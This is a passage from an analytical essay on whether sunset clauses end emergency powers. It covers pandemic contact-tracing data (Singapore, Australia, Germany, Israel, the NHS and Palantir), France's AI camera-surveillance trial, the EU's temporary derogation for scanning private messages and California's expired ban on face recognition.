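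The ASIO law fits the first half of Berman's argument well, since the opposition would not have supported it without an expiry date. The second half is too sweeping for other countries, since Britain reduced its detention limit and Australia eventually abolished ASIO's detention power. But her point about the president helps explain when powers end. In Canada, France and Britain, they ended when the leaders who had wanted them no longer had full control over whether to keep them. Canada's powers lapsed under a minority government, France ended its health emergency after Macron's allies lost their majority, and Britain's 28-day limit lapsed after a change of government.

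Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, is more optimistic and also relies on American cases. Lauenroth argues that sunset clauses shift power from the president back to Congress, and that Congress would probably have narrowed its 2001 authorisation of military force against terrorists if the law had contained one. That is plausible, but Australian legislators have used a renewal to expand a power instead.

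In *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, De Vries and Molloy apply the experience with anti-terrorism laws to the pandemic and conclude that sunset clauses can restore democratic accountability only if legislators carry out high-quality, evidence-based reviews. That seems right for accountability, but most of the pandemic powers ended whether or not anyone had reviewed them well.

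### Why did pandemic powers end more often?

One explanation is that people could see the threat shrinking. Health agencies published daily figures for deaths and hospital admissions, whereas a year without a terrorist attack could mean that the danger has gone or that the powers are working. Alsan and colleagues found that public willingness to give up rights fell along with cases and worry in the spring of 2020.

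Governments gave up their emergency powers while the virus was still spreading. When most of the Coronavirus Act's powers expired in March 2022, infections in the UK were close to a record high, but vaccines had made them much less deadly. It was enough for people to see that the threat had become manageable.

Emergency powers may continue even after the emergency has visibly ended. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 greatly reduced the threat that had justified Britain's 1974 law, yet Parliament made most of the law's powers permanent two years later. The government argued that it needed them against other kinds of terrorism, domestic and international. A law with such a broad purpose can still be justified after a particular conflict ends, while a law about one virus is harder to reuse.

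The pandemic restrictions also burdened almost everyone. Lockdowns kept tens of millions of people at home and closed their workplaces, whereas Britain put only 52 people under control orders. Most voters could support control orders without expecting to face one, just as most Americans expected surveillance after September 11 to target other people.

The Coronavirus Act offers a partial test of this explanation, because its powers dealt with the same disease under the same government and Parliament. Remote hearings, which saved courts time, were kept, while the power to detain possibly infectious people ended early. France's Parliament made the SILT powers permanent in July 2021 and ended the health emergency a year later. The SILT restrictions mostly affected a small number of suspects, while curfews affected the whole country. The burden on the majority cannot be the full explanation,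 since Britain's 28-day limit and Canada's two powers affected very few people and still lapsed.

The last explanation is that no permanent agency depended on the pandemic powers, whereas ASIO will still exist at the next renewal. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, told Parliament in 2025 that questioning was an "essential part" of how ASIO collects intelligence. But Britain built a large organisation for the pandemic, NHS Test and Trace, with a budget of £37 billion over two years, and that did not keep the emergency going. The explanation also fits Australia only partly, because Parliament kept the power to question children after ASIO had suggested ending it. Legislators may have worried about being blamed for an attack if they let the power go.

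Of the three explanations, the shared burden seems the best supported, and it seems to have helped that people could see the threat declining. But there are only a few cases, and most of the pandemic powers had both features, so their effects are hard to separate. Governments also gave up less than the expiry dates suggest. If another dangerous virus reached England, ministers could order a lockdown under the 1984 Act without asking Parliament to revive any power from 2020.

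## Which limits on pandemic data systems held once the urgency passed?

Unlike a lockdown, a database remains after an emergency until someone deletes it, and by then other people may want to use it. In 2020, governments took only weeks to build systems that recorded who had met whom, where people's phones had been and what was happening to hospital patients. They gave various assurances that the systems would be used only to fight COVID-19.

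Singapore's limit was a public promise, and it failed within a year. The limits set by an Australian criminal law and by the design of Google and Apple's phone system held much better. Israel's Supreme Court took a year to cut back the security service's phone tracking. In England, the emergency authority for sharing patient data ended in 2022, but the company that supplied the software is due to stay until 2029.

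### A promise in Singapore

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later handed out small tokens that did the same job. Nearby devices exchanged temporary codes by Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. People who tested positive gave their stored codes to the health authorities, whose server could match each code to a phone number. Ministers said they would use the data only for contact tracing.

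On 4 January 2021, however, a junior home affairs minister told Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) reports that the police had already used TraceTogether data in a murder investigation.

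Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* reports that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the original assurance, said he "had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier". This is quite believable, because a general police power applies to every new database unless a law makes an exception, so a minister can unknowingly break such a promise on the day he makes it.

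The government admitted its error within days in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised to put limits into law. It introduced the bill on 1 February under a Certificate of Urgency, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), and Parliament passed it the next day. Police may now obtain contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime. The list from Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, includes murder, kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty.

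The law gave people less protection than they had been promised, but more than they had under the Criminal Procedure Code. It also left some awkward cases. Tan's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* speech (2021) records that two MPs asked what would happen if prosecutors later reduced a serious charge to a minor one, or if the data revealed a separate minor offence.

People who had joined because of the promise had little chance to leave, since from May 2021 they needed the app or a token to enter many workplaces and shopping centres. When Singapore closed the programme in February 2023, the government said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with a 2020 murder case.

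### Prison for misuse in Australia

Australia's COVIDSafe app, launched in April 2020, borrowed Singapore's basic design, including a central store that could identify a patient's contacts. But within three weeks Parliament amended the Privacy Act to make it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. The amendments overrode other laws that would have allowed access, so Australian police could not rely on a general power as Singapore's police had. The amendments also made it an offence to force anyone to use the app.

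The law governing Australia's COVIDSafe app required the health minister to end the scheme once the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to work, but it set no expiry date. The minister signed the Federal Register of Legislation's *Privacy (Public Health Contact Information) (end of the COVIDSafe data period) Determination* (2022) on 31 July 2022, and it took effect on 16 August. The health department then had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app and delete the central store.

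The privacy regulator, OAIC, confirmed that the department had deleted all the app data in the store. Its fuller audit, *COVIDSafe assessment 5 obligations after the end of the COVIDSafe data period*, found that the department had complied with "most aspects" of the section on deletion and notification, and suggested ways to reduce the remaining privacy risks.

Intelligence agencies collected some data from the COVIDSafe app. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* explains that the Privacy Act allows this when an agency is lawfully collecting something else. For example, an agency that copies a suspect's phone under a warrant may also copy the app's records. The intelligence watchdog found no evidence that anyone had decrypted, accessed or used the data, and reached the same conclusion in its contribution to OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report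 November 2021–May 2022* (2022). Few countries could have established even this much, because it required an inspector with access to the agencies' secret work.

The limit held, but nobody had much reason to break it. Fewer than 800 people uploaded their contacts to the central store. The health minister who shut the app down said it had cost A$21 million and had found two infections and 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed. The police would have had far more reason to want access to a store with millions of useful records.

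Based on the same figures, ministers could have concluded long before August 2022 that the app wasn't working. The ending provision was weak because it let them decide when to reach that conclusion, and it was a newly elected government that did so.

### Records that stay on the phone

Google and Apple took a different approach with exposure notification, which they announced in April 2020 and offered to public health authorities for use in their apps. Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit near each other on a train for half an hour.

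1. Each day Anna's phone generates a random secret key and stores it.
2. The phone uses that day's key to calculate a new code for each ten-minute interval, which makes 144 codes a day. It broadcasts the current code by Bluetooth. Without the key, nobody can tell that two of the codes came from the same phone.
3. Ben's phone stores the codes it hears, with the time and signal strength, and deletes them after about two weeks. It does not record where he was.
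4. Anna tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads its daily keys for the period when she may have been infectious, up to 14 days. It does not upload the codes it heard from other people.
5. Ben's phone regularly downloads the keys of everyone who has reported an infection. It recalculates the codes that those keys would have produced and compares them with the ones it has stored.
6. If enough of them match, and the signal suggests that the phones were close for long enough, Ben's phone warns him.

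In exposure notification systems, the server holds random keys from people who tested positive, but no record of who met whom. A police request to the health authority would therefore produce almost nothing useful. Officers could still seize a user's phone, but they would find a list of codes without names or places. In TraceTogether and COVIDSafe, the authorities could work out whom an infected person had met, so a law had to stop them from using that information for other purposes.

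In 2021 researchers at the company AppCensus found a flaw in the design. Android phones were writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, so those apps' makers could have linked codes to people. Google issued a fix.

A bigger objection is that Google and Apple, two unelected companies, were setting terms for governments. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to share the list of venues they had visited. Health officials had a good reason to want that list, since it could show where outbreaks had started. The rule against collecting locations held because the companies controlled the phones, and they were equally free to relax it.

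The app for England and Wales was useful even with its privacy protections. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020 according to one method, and 594,000 according to another.

### The restaurant in Mainz

Germany's official warning app used exposure notification, but many restaurants and bars also used a private app called Luca. Guests scanned a code when they arrived, and Luca recorded their full name, address, phone number and length of stay, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). The central system stored these records encrypted. The health department could read them only after the venue unlocked them, and the venue could not read them alone.

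In late November 2021, a man fell after leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that police wanted witnesses, and that the local health department, at their request, simulated an infection at the restaurant as a pretext to ask for the guest list. Police obtained the details of 21 people. When the case became public, the state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings, as announced in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022).

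German law already restricted such contact data to tracing infections, so Mainz had both a statutory purpose limit, like Australia's, and encryption. Both failed because the health department, which was supposed to guard the data, helped the police. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) points out that nobody could have misused the Google and Apple system this way, since it does not track locations.

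The police were looking for witnesses to a death, and the harm to the 21 guests was probably small. But DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians warned the case helped groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions. Contact tracing works only if people take part, so one unlawful search can reduce r (the share of the loss that the technology prevents) for everyone.

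### The courts and Israel's phone tracking

In March 2020 the Israeli government told the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to use its existing counter-terrorism technology on people with COVID-19. The service compared an infected person's movements with those of nearby phones to find out who had been close. Supreme Court Justice Isaac Amit later called Israel "the only Western democracy that enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the pandemic, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

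The Israeli Supreme Court first intervened on 26 April 2020, holding that the government needed explicit legislation to continue its COVID-19 tracking. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, found it remarkable that judges were willing to halt what the government called a key safety programme during an emergency. Posner and Vermeule would have advised the judges to defer to the government.

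Tracking stopped in June but resumed in July, when infections surged and parliament passed a law allowing it where "an epidemiological investigation cannot be completed otherwise". This was the public vote the court had asked for, and it gave the programme a firmer legal basis. CTV News' *Israeli court limits use of spy agency to track virus cases* says the approval initially lasted three weeks, but the authorities extended it repeatedly and kept details of the method secret.

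On 1 March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court further restricted the Shin Bet's phone tracking of Covid-19 contacts. From 14 March the agency could track contacts only in individual cases where a patient refused to cooperate or gave no details of contacts, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won’t cooperate*. Reuters' *Israel's Supreme Court curbs use of phone tracking for Covid-19 carriers* (2021) reports that the judges feared a temporary measure was gradually becoming permanent. The judges left the law in force. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) notes that the court also required the government to set clear criteria for the remaining cases.

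This ruling sharply reduced actual use of the tracking, which is more than most of the surveillance votes in Congress achieved. But when the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government used emergency regulations to resume tracking people infected with it. The court declined to stop this, and the government ended it within a week. The Shin Bet had the technology before the pandemic and still has it, so only legal limits prevent a frightened government from tracking people this way again.

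### England's data store

In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices requiring NHS bodies, family doctors and councils to share confidential patient information where this would help against COVID-19. The notices let them do this without asking patients. The first notices were due to expire that September. Ministers extended them four times, without needing a vote in Parliament, and let them lapse on 30 June 2022.

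The NHS also built a COVID-19 data store, which combined information such as hospital admissions, bed numbers and test results. Palantir, an American company known for its work with intelligence agencies, supplied software for analysing the data. NHS officials said at the outset that they would close the store once they had contained the outbreak, but Palantir's work continued through a series of contracts.

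| Start | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 3 months | £1 |
| Mid-2020 | To December 2020 | £1 million |
| December 2020 | 2 years | £23 million |
| January 2023 | 6 months | £11.5 million |
| June 2023 | 1 year | About £25 million |
| March 2024 | 3 years, with extensions up to 7 | Up to £330 million |

The last contract, for the Federated Data Platform, went to a consortium led by Palantir. In a debate recorded by Hansard (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley put its value higher, saying it was approaching £500 million.

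The campaign group Foxglove challenged the early deals in court. In 2021 the government conceded and agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond COVID-19. The agreement delayed a long-term contract but did not prevent one. Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, says Palantir had long aimed for "vendor lock-in", making it too difficult for a customer to leave.

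The platform differs from the old store in more than name. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes it as a layer over hospitals' existing databases. It gives staff a single view without copying everything into one place. Each hospital trust and regional care board controls its own version. NHS England, the national body, runs another, and local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data with it.

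NHS England also says that Palantir won a competition, but by the award in November 2023 the company had spent more than three and a half years learning how NHS data worked. The £1 contract from the first weeks of the pandemic seemed too small to need a competition, but it may have been the most valuable of the six because it gave Palantir that early experience.

### Why the NHS wants to keep the platform

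The NHS justifies the platform mainly by its use in routine care rather than for COVID-19. Hospital staff planning an operation may have to search several computer systems to see what the patient needs and which theatre is free. The platform is supposed to bring that information together so that staff can fill cancelled slots, discharge patients sooner and shorten waiting lists. If it does, the work's origin in an emergency is a poor reason to scrap it.

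In a written answer of April 2026, Ahmed's *NHS* (2026), a health minister told MPs that the NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP) programme was significantly exceeding its forecasts. By June, 168 trusts had signed up, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. Officials also insist that the supplier does not control the data, which "remains under NHS control at all times" (Digital Health News, *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review*).

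The evidence for the benefits is weaker than those statements suggest. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) says that 29 trusts listed as benefiting had not used the system. It also says that ministers kept using a figure that the statistics regulator had criticised as misleading. Good Law Project has an interest in finding faults because it is campaigning to remove Palantir, but the regulator has no such interest.

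Foxglove's best-known figure is no better as evidence than the government's. Foxglove found that a third of the trusts using the platform's tools were performing fewer operations than before. The other two-thirds were not, and neither share shows much about the tools' effect without a comparison with similar trusts that did not use them.

NHS England also weakened the assurance about control by giving the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, an incorrect description of who could see identifiable patient information on the platform. Patient Safety Learning's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* reports that a minister told MPs in June 2026 she was "very sorry".

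### Will Palantir leave in 2029?

The contract had something close to a sunset clause, because its first term was due to end in March 2027 unless ministers extended it. Two parliamentary committees wanted ministers to let it end. One of them, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called for an in-house replacement or a British provider in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

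Ministers extended Palantir's contract instead. James Frith, a health minister, announced in the House of Commons on 16 November 2026 that the company would stay until March 2029. EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS* gives the government's reason as continuity of care. A review had reportedly concluded that the NHS could not practically replace Palantir within four months. That may well be true, but the government had known the deadline since it signed the contract, and it created the urgency itself by waiting. Ministers in Australia have done the same by waiting until counter-terrorism powers were about to expire.

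Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, makes the good objection that ministers could have ended the contract in 2027 without switching anything off, because it obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after a termination. Patients might not have noticed whether ministers ended the contract or extended it. But a termination would have committed the NHS to leaving, whereas the extension keeps open two further one-year options that could take the contract to 2031.

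Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). He promised that the next system would use open standards, which should make it easier to change suppliers, but did not say whether Palantir could bid.

The timetable leaves little room for delay. The NHS will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. A search that starts in July would finish around January 2029, two months before the contract ends, while one that starts in December would finish in June, three months after. Either way, the new supplier would still have to connect well over a hundred trusts.

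The NHS is becoming more dependent on the platform. In another answer, Ahmed said that the government expects every trust and care board to join it and start using its main tools by 2028/29, the last year of the extended contract. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of whether the platform works, but the final report is not due until 2029, when the NHS should already be choosing the replacement.

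## What has happened to expiry dates written for AI systems?

Few laws on AI have reached an expiry date. In France, the legal power for police to analyse camera images with software expired and lapsed for some months. The same happened across the EU to the power for companies to scan private messages for child abuse. Legislators then restored both powers, and France went on to extend its camera trial to the end of 2030 and open it to many more places. In California, a ban on face recognition expired, and attempts to bring it back failed.

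### The limits on French camera software

France's 2023 camera law let software look for only eight kinds of event, which the government listed in a decree that August: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground after a fall, overly dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, intrusions into closed areas, and people or vehicles going the wrong way.

The software is not allowed to identify anyone. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a French Senate report, lists among the safeguards a ban on face recognition and other biometrics and a ban on linking the results to other personal data. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about a person, so someone has to look at the images first. A prefect, the government's local representative, had to authorise each use, for at most a month at a time. The Conseil constitutionnel added that the prefect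 had to withdraw an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer held.

Officials mostly kept to these rules. The privacy regulator, CNIL, carried out six inspections during the Games and three afterwards, and told the senators that the uses it had seen were generally ones the law allowed. The senators report one procedural breach, in which the Paris police published the order authorising the software for the start of the Olympics five days after switching it on.

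### What the trial found

The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. Together they ran the software 47 times, at about 30 events and on roughly 800 cameras, for about €0.9 million. Cannes used a product from Videtics, and the other three used one from Wintics.

The Comité d'évaluation judged each use separately, and the results varied widely.

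| Event | Committee's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Broadly satisfactory | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false |
| Wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false |
| Dense crowd | Broadly satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct alerts, 41 false |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | SNCF: only two detected |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | SNCF: 206 correct alerts, 423 false |
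| Weapon | Uneven | Cannes: false alerts for people scratching their noses |
| Fire | Very poor | Mistook car lights and illuminated signs for flames |
| Person on the ground | Very poor | Cannes: mistook the pavement for a person |

Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false and 81 were correct but for cleaning equipment, which left 21 that SNCF thought relevant. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. RATP's software raised 1,569 correct alerts during the Games, mostly for intrusions, but staff passed only 14 of them to the command post.

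The alerts rarely led staff or police to intervene. SNCF staff intervened seven times and wrote one offence report, against someone who had entered a closed tunnel. In another case, an SNCF operator responded to an alert about a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, and the police arrested the person further along. RATP wrote no offence reports. The Paris police intervened once, over an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue.

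The software raised 37,194 alarms during the Cannes film festival. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer to the scene. The software worked better at later events in Cannes, after staff had picked lower cameras and adjusted the settings with the supplier, although at the marathon it had the runners' direction reversed. The only alert that sent officers out was for a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair. Municipal police made no arrests from any alert.

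Hardly anyone measured how much the software missed. To count false negatives, a person has to watch the same video and note what the software failed to flag. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had spotted two police patrols entering a monitored zone, but nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. The police checked when the committee asked, and found that there had been only two. The committee had also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag somewhere, to test whether the software detected them.

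This omission matters because some operators had set the software to raise few alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd movement so high that it recorded none during the Olympics. Such settings reduce false alarms but can also make the software miss real events. Without knowing how often a detector fails, nobody can estimate r, the share of the feared loss that it prevents.

The Olympics were the government's reason for the trial, but they were a poor place to hold one because there were so many police officers and volunteers that they could usually see trouble themselves. At one stadium, the police pointed an AI camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The committee saw value mainly where there were few staff, such as on a large uninhabited island near the rowing course. It concluded that the trial did not support any general verdict on AI in video surveillance.

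### How weak evidence became a reason to continue

In February 2025, Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, so Parliament should extend the trial. They praised the government for running a real experiment, which they said was rare, and insisted that any permanent law should depend on proof that the system worked. They also wanted to test it away from big events, in clearly defined places with serious security risks, and to make the evaluation committee more independent.

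This makes sense if the aim is to learn. Most of the events lasted only two or three days, and users got better at setting up the software over time. Dumont and de La Gontrie also point out that counting interventions understates the software's value, because an alert can help an operator rule out a danger without sending anyone.

But a sunset clause is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a power. If inconclusive results justify an extension, a badly measured trial is more likely to continue than a well-measured one that shows the system failing. All four users wanted to keep the software, though they had rarely checked what it missed. Parliament could also have continued intrusion detection, which worked fairly well, and dropped the detection of fires and falls, an option the evaluation committee had raised.

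The French government tried to extend the trial to the end of 2027 through an amendment to the transport security bill. French law requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link to the bill it changes. The trial expired on 31 March 2025, and on 24 April the Conseil constitutionnel found no such link and struck out the extension. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, cites the ruling in a submission to the court on another law.

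The power stayed lapsed for almost a year. There seems to be no evidence that the four official users kept running the software during that time, so the lapse probably did restrain them temporarily. But it happened because of a drafting mistake, not because of anyone's view of the results. Some local authorities and private bodies had never waited for permission. The evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that they were running similar software outside the trial, and said this had to stop.

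On 20 March 2026 a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until 31 December 2027. The Games will take place in the French Alps in February 2030, more than two years after that date. In the committee debate on the bill, one speaker said time had run short for the 2024 Games and gave the camera software as one of two examples, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

### From big events to permanent sites

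Within months Parliament was debating a further extension, this time in a public-order bill known as RIPOST, whose full title refers to "immediate responses" to disorder. The camera trial was a small part of the bill, and Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) mentions only dangerous driving stunts, firework mortars, nitrous oxide and raves in its title.

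The Assembly's law committee first deleted the extension by adopting *Amendement n° CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026). The two deputies cited the poor results and argued that no public or scientific documentation yet showed that the technology worked. The government restored the extension in July through *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), which attributes the wider scope to the senators' report. Fégné, Garot and colleagues from the Socialist group proposed keeping the 2027 end date, but the final text set it at 31 December 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026).

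When the government restored the article, the March extension still had about 18 months left, so Parliament could have learned very little from it. The new law also postpones the next official evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

The joint committee's text, which the Assemblée nationale (2026) published in July, now allows the software to be used at any event particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, including political events such as an international summit. It also allows use in public buildings and other places open to the public that face the same risks, such as a tourist site. The interior minister decides which places qualify.

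The length of an authorisation depends on the place. Events still get one month, which the prefect can renew. Places at risk because of exceptional circumstances get up to three months, also renewable. Places at permanent risk get an authorisation that lasts as long as the one for the camera system. Prefects normally grant camera authorisations for five years, so the software at such a site could run until the trial ends without further approval. The prefect must still suspend any authorisation if the conditions for it no longer hold.

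La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the three-month authorisations as almost permanent, because prefects can renew them for as long as the threat lasts. The rule for permanently exposed sites is even looser. The group sees the sequence as a "strategy of small steps" that gets people used to the technology while avoiding a proper debate. The evidence on time and place fits that description. A trial of less than two years for big events is now due to last until 2030 and covers places with no event.

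The small steps have not included face recognition, even though the Senate passed a bill on biometric recognition in public places in June 2023, before the camera trial began. RIPOST keeps the trial's ban on face recognition. The wider scope is also a sensible response to the Olympics being untypical, since a quiet railway site at night would be a fairer test than a stadium full of police. But the article extending the trial does not require users to count the events they miss, so the 2030 evaluation could have the same problem as the first.

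Parliament did refuse one further step, a separate trial in shops to detect theft. *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026) proposed running it until 31 December 2031. Midy later tried to add the idea to RIPOST, but the joint committee removed it. La Quadrature du Net says that many shops already use theft-detection software, although both CNIL and France's highest administrative court have found it illegal. For those shops, a temporary law would mainly legalise what they already do.

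### The algorithm that France made permanent

France has previously turned temporary authority for a surveillance algorithm into permanent law. A 2015 intelligence law let the government require telecoms and internet companies to run algorithms on their customers' connection data, such as who contacted whom and when, to look for patterns that suggested terrorism. The algorithms did not read messages or reveal names. If one flagged a possible threat, the prime minister could authorise intelligence officers to identify the person, after consulting an independent oversight commission.

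Parliament set the power to expire at the end of 2018. The first algorithm did not start until October 2017, so legislators would have had little more than a year's results to judge. They postponed the expiry to 2020 and then to 2021, and in July 2021 they made the power permanent. They also let the algorithms analyse full web addresses, which can show what someone has been reading.

In 2024 Parliament allowed the algorithms to look for foreign interference, and in 2025 for drug trafficking and other organised crime. Both additions are trials that end in 2028. The expiry dates now apply only to these additions, so if both lapsed, the algorithms would still search for terrorists under the permanent law. RIPOST also lets the intelligence services use algorithms to analyse the journeys that number-plate readers record.

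### Scanning private messages in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of private messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let companies providing messaging and email services choose to scan for child sexual abuse while legislators negotiated a permanent law. The exemption was due to last three years. In 2024 legislators had still not agreed on a permanent law, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

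Services mainly use two methods. In hash matching, software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified as abuse. The better systems still recognise an image after someone has resized it or changed it slightly. A match is usually reliable, but the method can find only images already on the list.

Classifiers are AI models that estimate how likely it is that an unfamiliar image shows abuse, or that an adult is grooming a child in a conversation. They can find a victim nobody knew about, but they make more mistakes, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with the pandemic's antibody tests. Suppose a service checks a billion images, of which one in a million shows abuse. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 990 abusive images and about a million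 innocent ones.

Child-protection groups have a strong case for scanning. Every copy of a known image continues the harm to a real child, and hash matching can help stop those copies spreading without anyone reading ordinary messages. A report can also lead the police to a person who is still abusing children. When messaging services first came under the ePrivacy rules in December 2020, before the derogation existed, Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe. Reports of abuse connected with the EU fell by 58% over the following months, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A count of reports doesn't show how many children the police protected, but a fall of that size suggests that a lot of abuse goes unnoticed without scanning.

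On 11 March 2026 most members of the European Parliament backed allowing some scanning to continue, by extending the derogation to August 2027 with a narrower scope than the European Commission had proposed. Talks with the Council, which represents national governments, then failed. On 26 March members rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The derogation expired after 3 April.

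Some companies said they would continue voluntary measures anyway. Google and Microsoft had also continued in December 2020, when Facebook stopped. The lapse therefore probably changed the companies' legal position more than their overall behavior, and it is unclear how much scanning stopped.

### How 314 votes lost to 276

The derogation returned in the summer by an unusual route. According to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), a critical account by the European digital rights network EDRi, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, suggested that the governments press ahead despite the March vote. The governments sent the text back for a second reading. Metsola's group, the centre-right European People's Party, then used an urgency procedure to bypass the civil liberties committee and put the vote on the agenda of the last session before the summer break.

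At second reading, the Council's text passes unless a majority of all members, present or not, votes to reject or amend it, which in this case required 360 votes. The vote was 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the text, 46 votes short of that majority. More than 100 members were absent, which had the same effect as voting for the derogation.

A sunset clause normally requires a power's supporters to find a majority to keep it. The derogation's supporters failed to do so in March, and it expired. By July, their opponents needed a majority instead, and a larger one than usual. The second-reading rules are a normal part of EU law, but here they removed the main advantage that an expiry date gives a power's opponents.

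Two other amendments came even closer to passing. One would have banned scanning for abuse images that nobody had yet identified, and received 345 votes for and 237 against. The other would have banned scanning for grooming, and received 346 for and 254 against. Together they would have ruled out the main uses of classifiers and left hash matching in place. That would have been a good compromise, because companies could have kept finding known images while putting far fewer innocent people under suspicion.

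Opponents did reach 360 votes on encryption. The new derogation excludes messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. It also rules out client-side scanning, which checks a message on the user's phone before the phone encrypts it. Opponents could not stop the renewal but won a limit, as in some American fights over surveillance powers such as Section 702. The limit may matter more later than it does now, because companies could not read encrypted messages on their own servers anyway. EDRi says that negotiators on the permanent law have also agreed to protect encryption.

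The derogation has applied again since 31 July 2026 and will end on 3 April 2028. By then a measure meant to last three years will have been in force for most of seven years. The expiry date was supposed to push the EU to agree a permanent law, but each extension has made it easier to keep negotiating. Parliament was ready for talks in November 2023, but the Council did not settle its position until November 2025.

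### California's three-year ban

In 2019 California banned police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras. The American Civil Liberties Union had run photographs of the state's 120 legislators through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them to arrest photographs. State Assembly member Phil Ting, one of the 26, sponsored the ban. He wanted a permanent ban but accepted a three-year limit to get it passed.

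The ban on face recognition took effect in January 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023. A bill to make it permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022, and later attempts to restore it also failed. Because the ban expired automatically, supporters of face recognition only had to block a new law and did not have to show that the software had become more accurate.

Police did not all start matching faces the day after California's ban ended. In 2019, on the advice of its ethics board, Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, had decided not to put face matching in its products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watchlist. California's ban therefore covered years when the main supplier was not selling the technology, and ended before it was ready. San Francisco's ban on face recognition by city departments, also from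 2019, has no expiry date, so its supporters did not need to win another vote to keep it.

A safeguard with an expiry date can be renewed. A 2024 Utah law required businesses to tell people in some situations that they were dealing with generative AI. It was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. The rule was easy to follow and the state had narrowed it, which probably made renewal easier than it would be for a ban that police opposed.

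### Expiry dates in American AI bills

Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that get in the way of testing or selling their products. Each waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it for up to ten years in total. Most AI products will be obsolete long before then, so for many companies a waiver that officials kept renewing would in effect be permanent.

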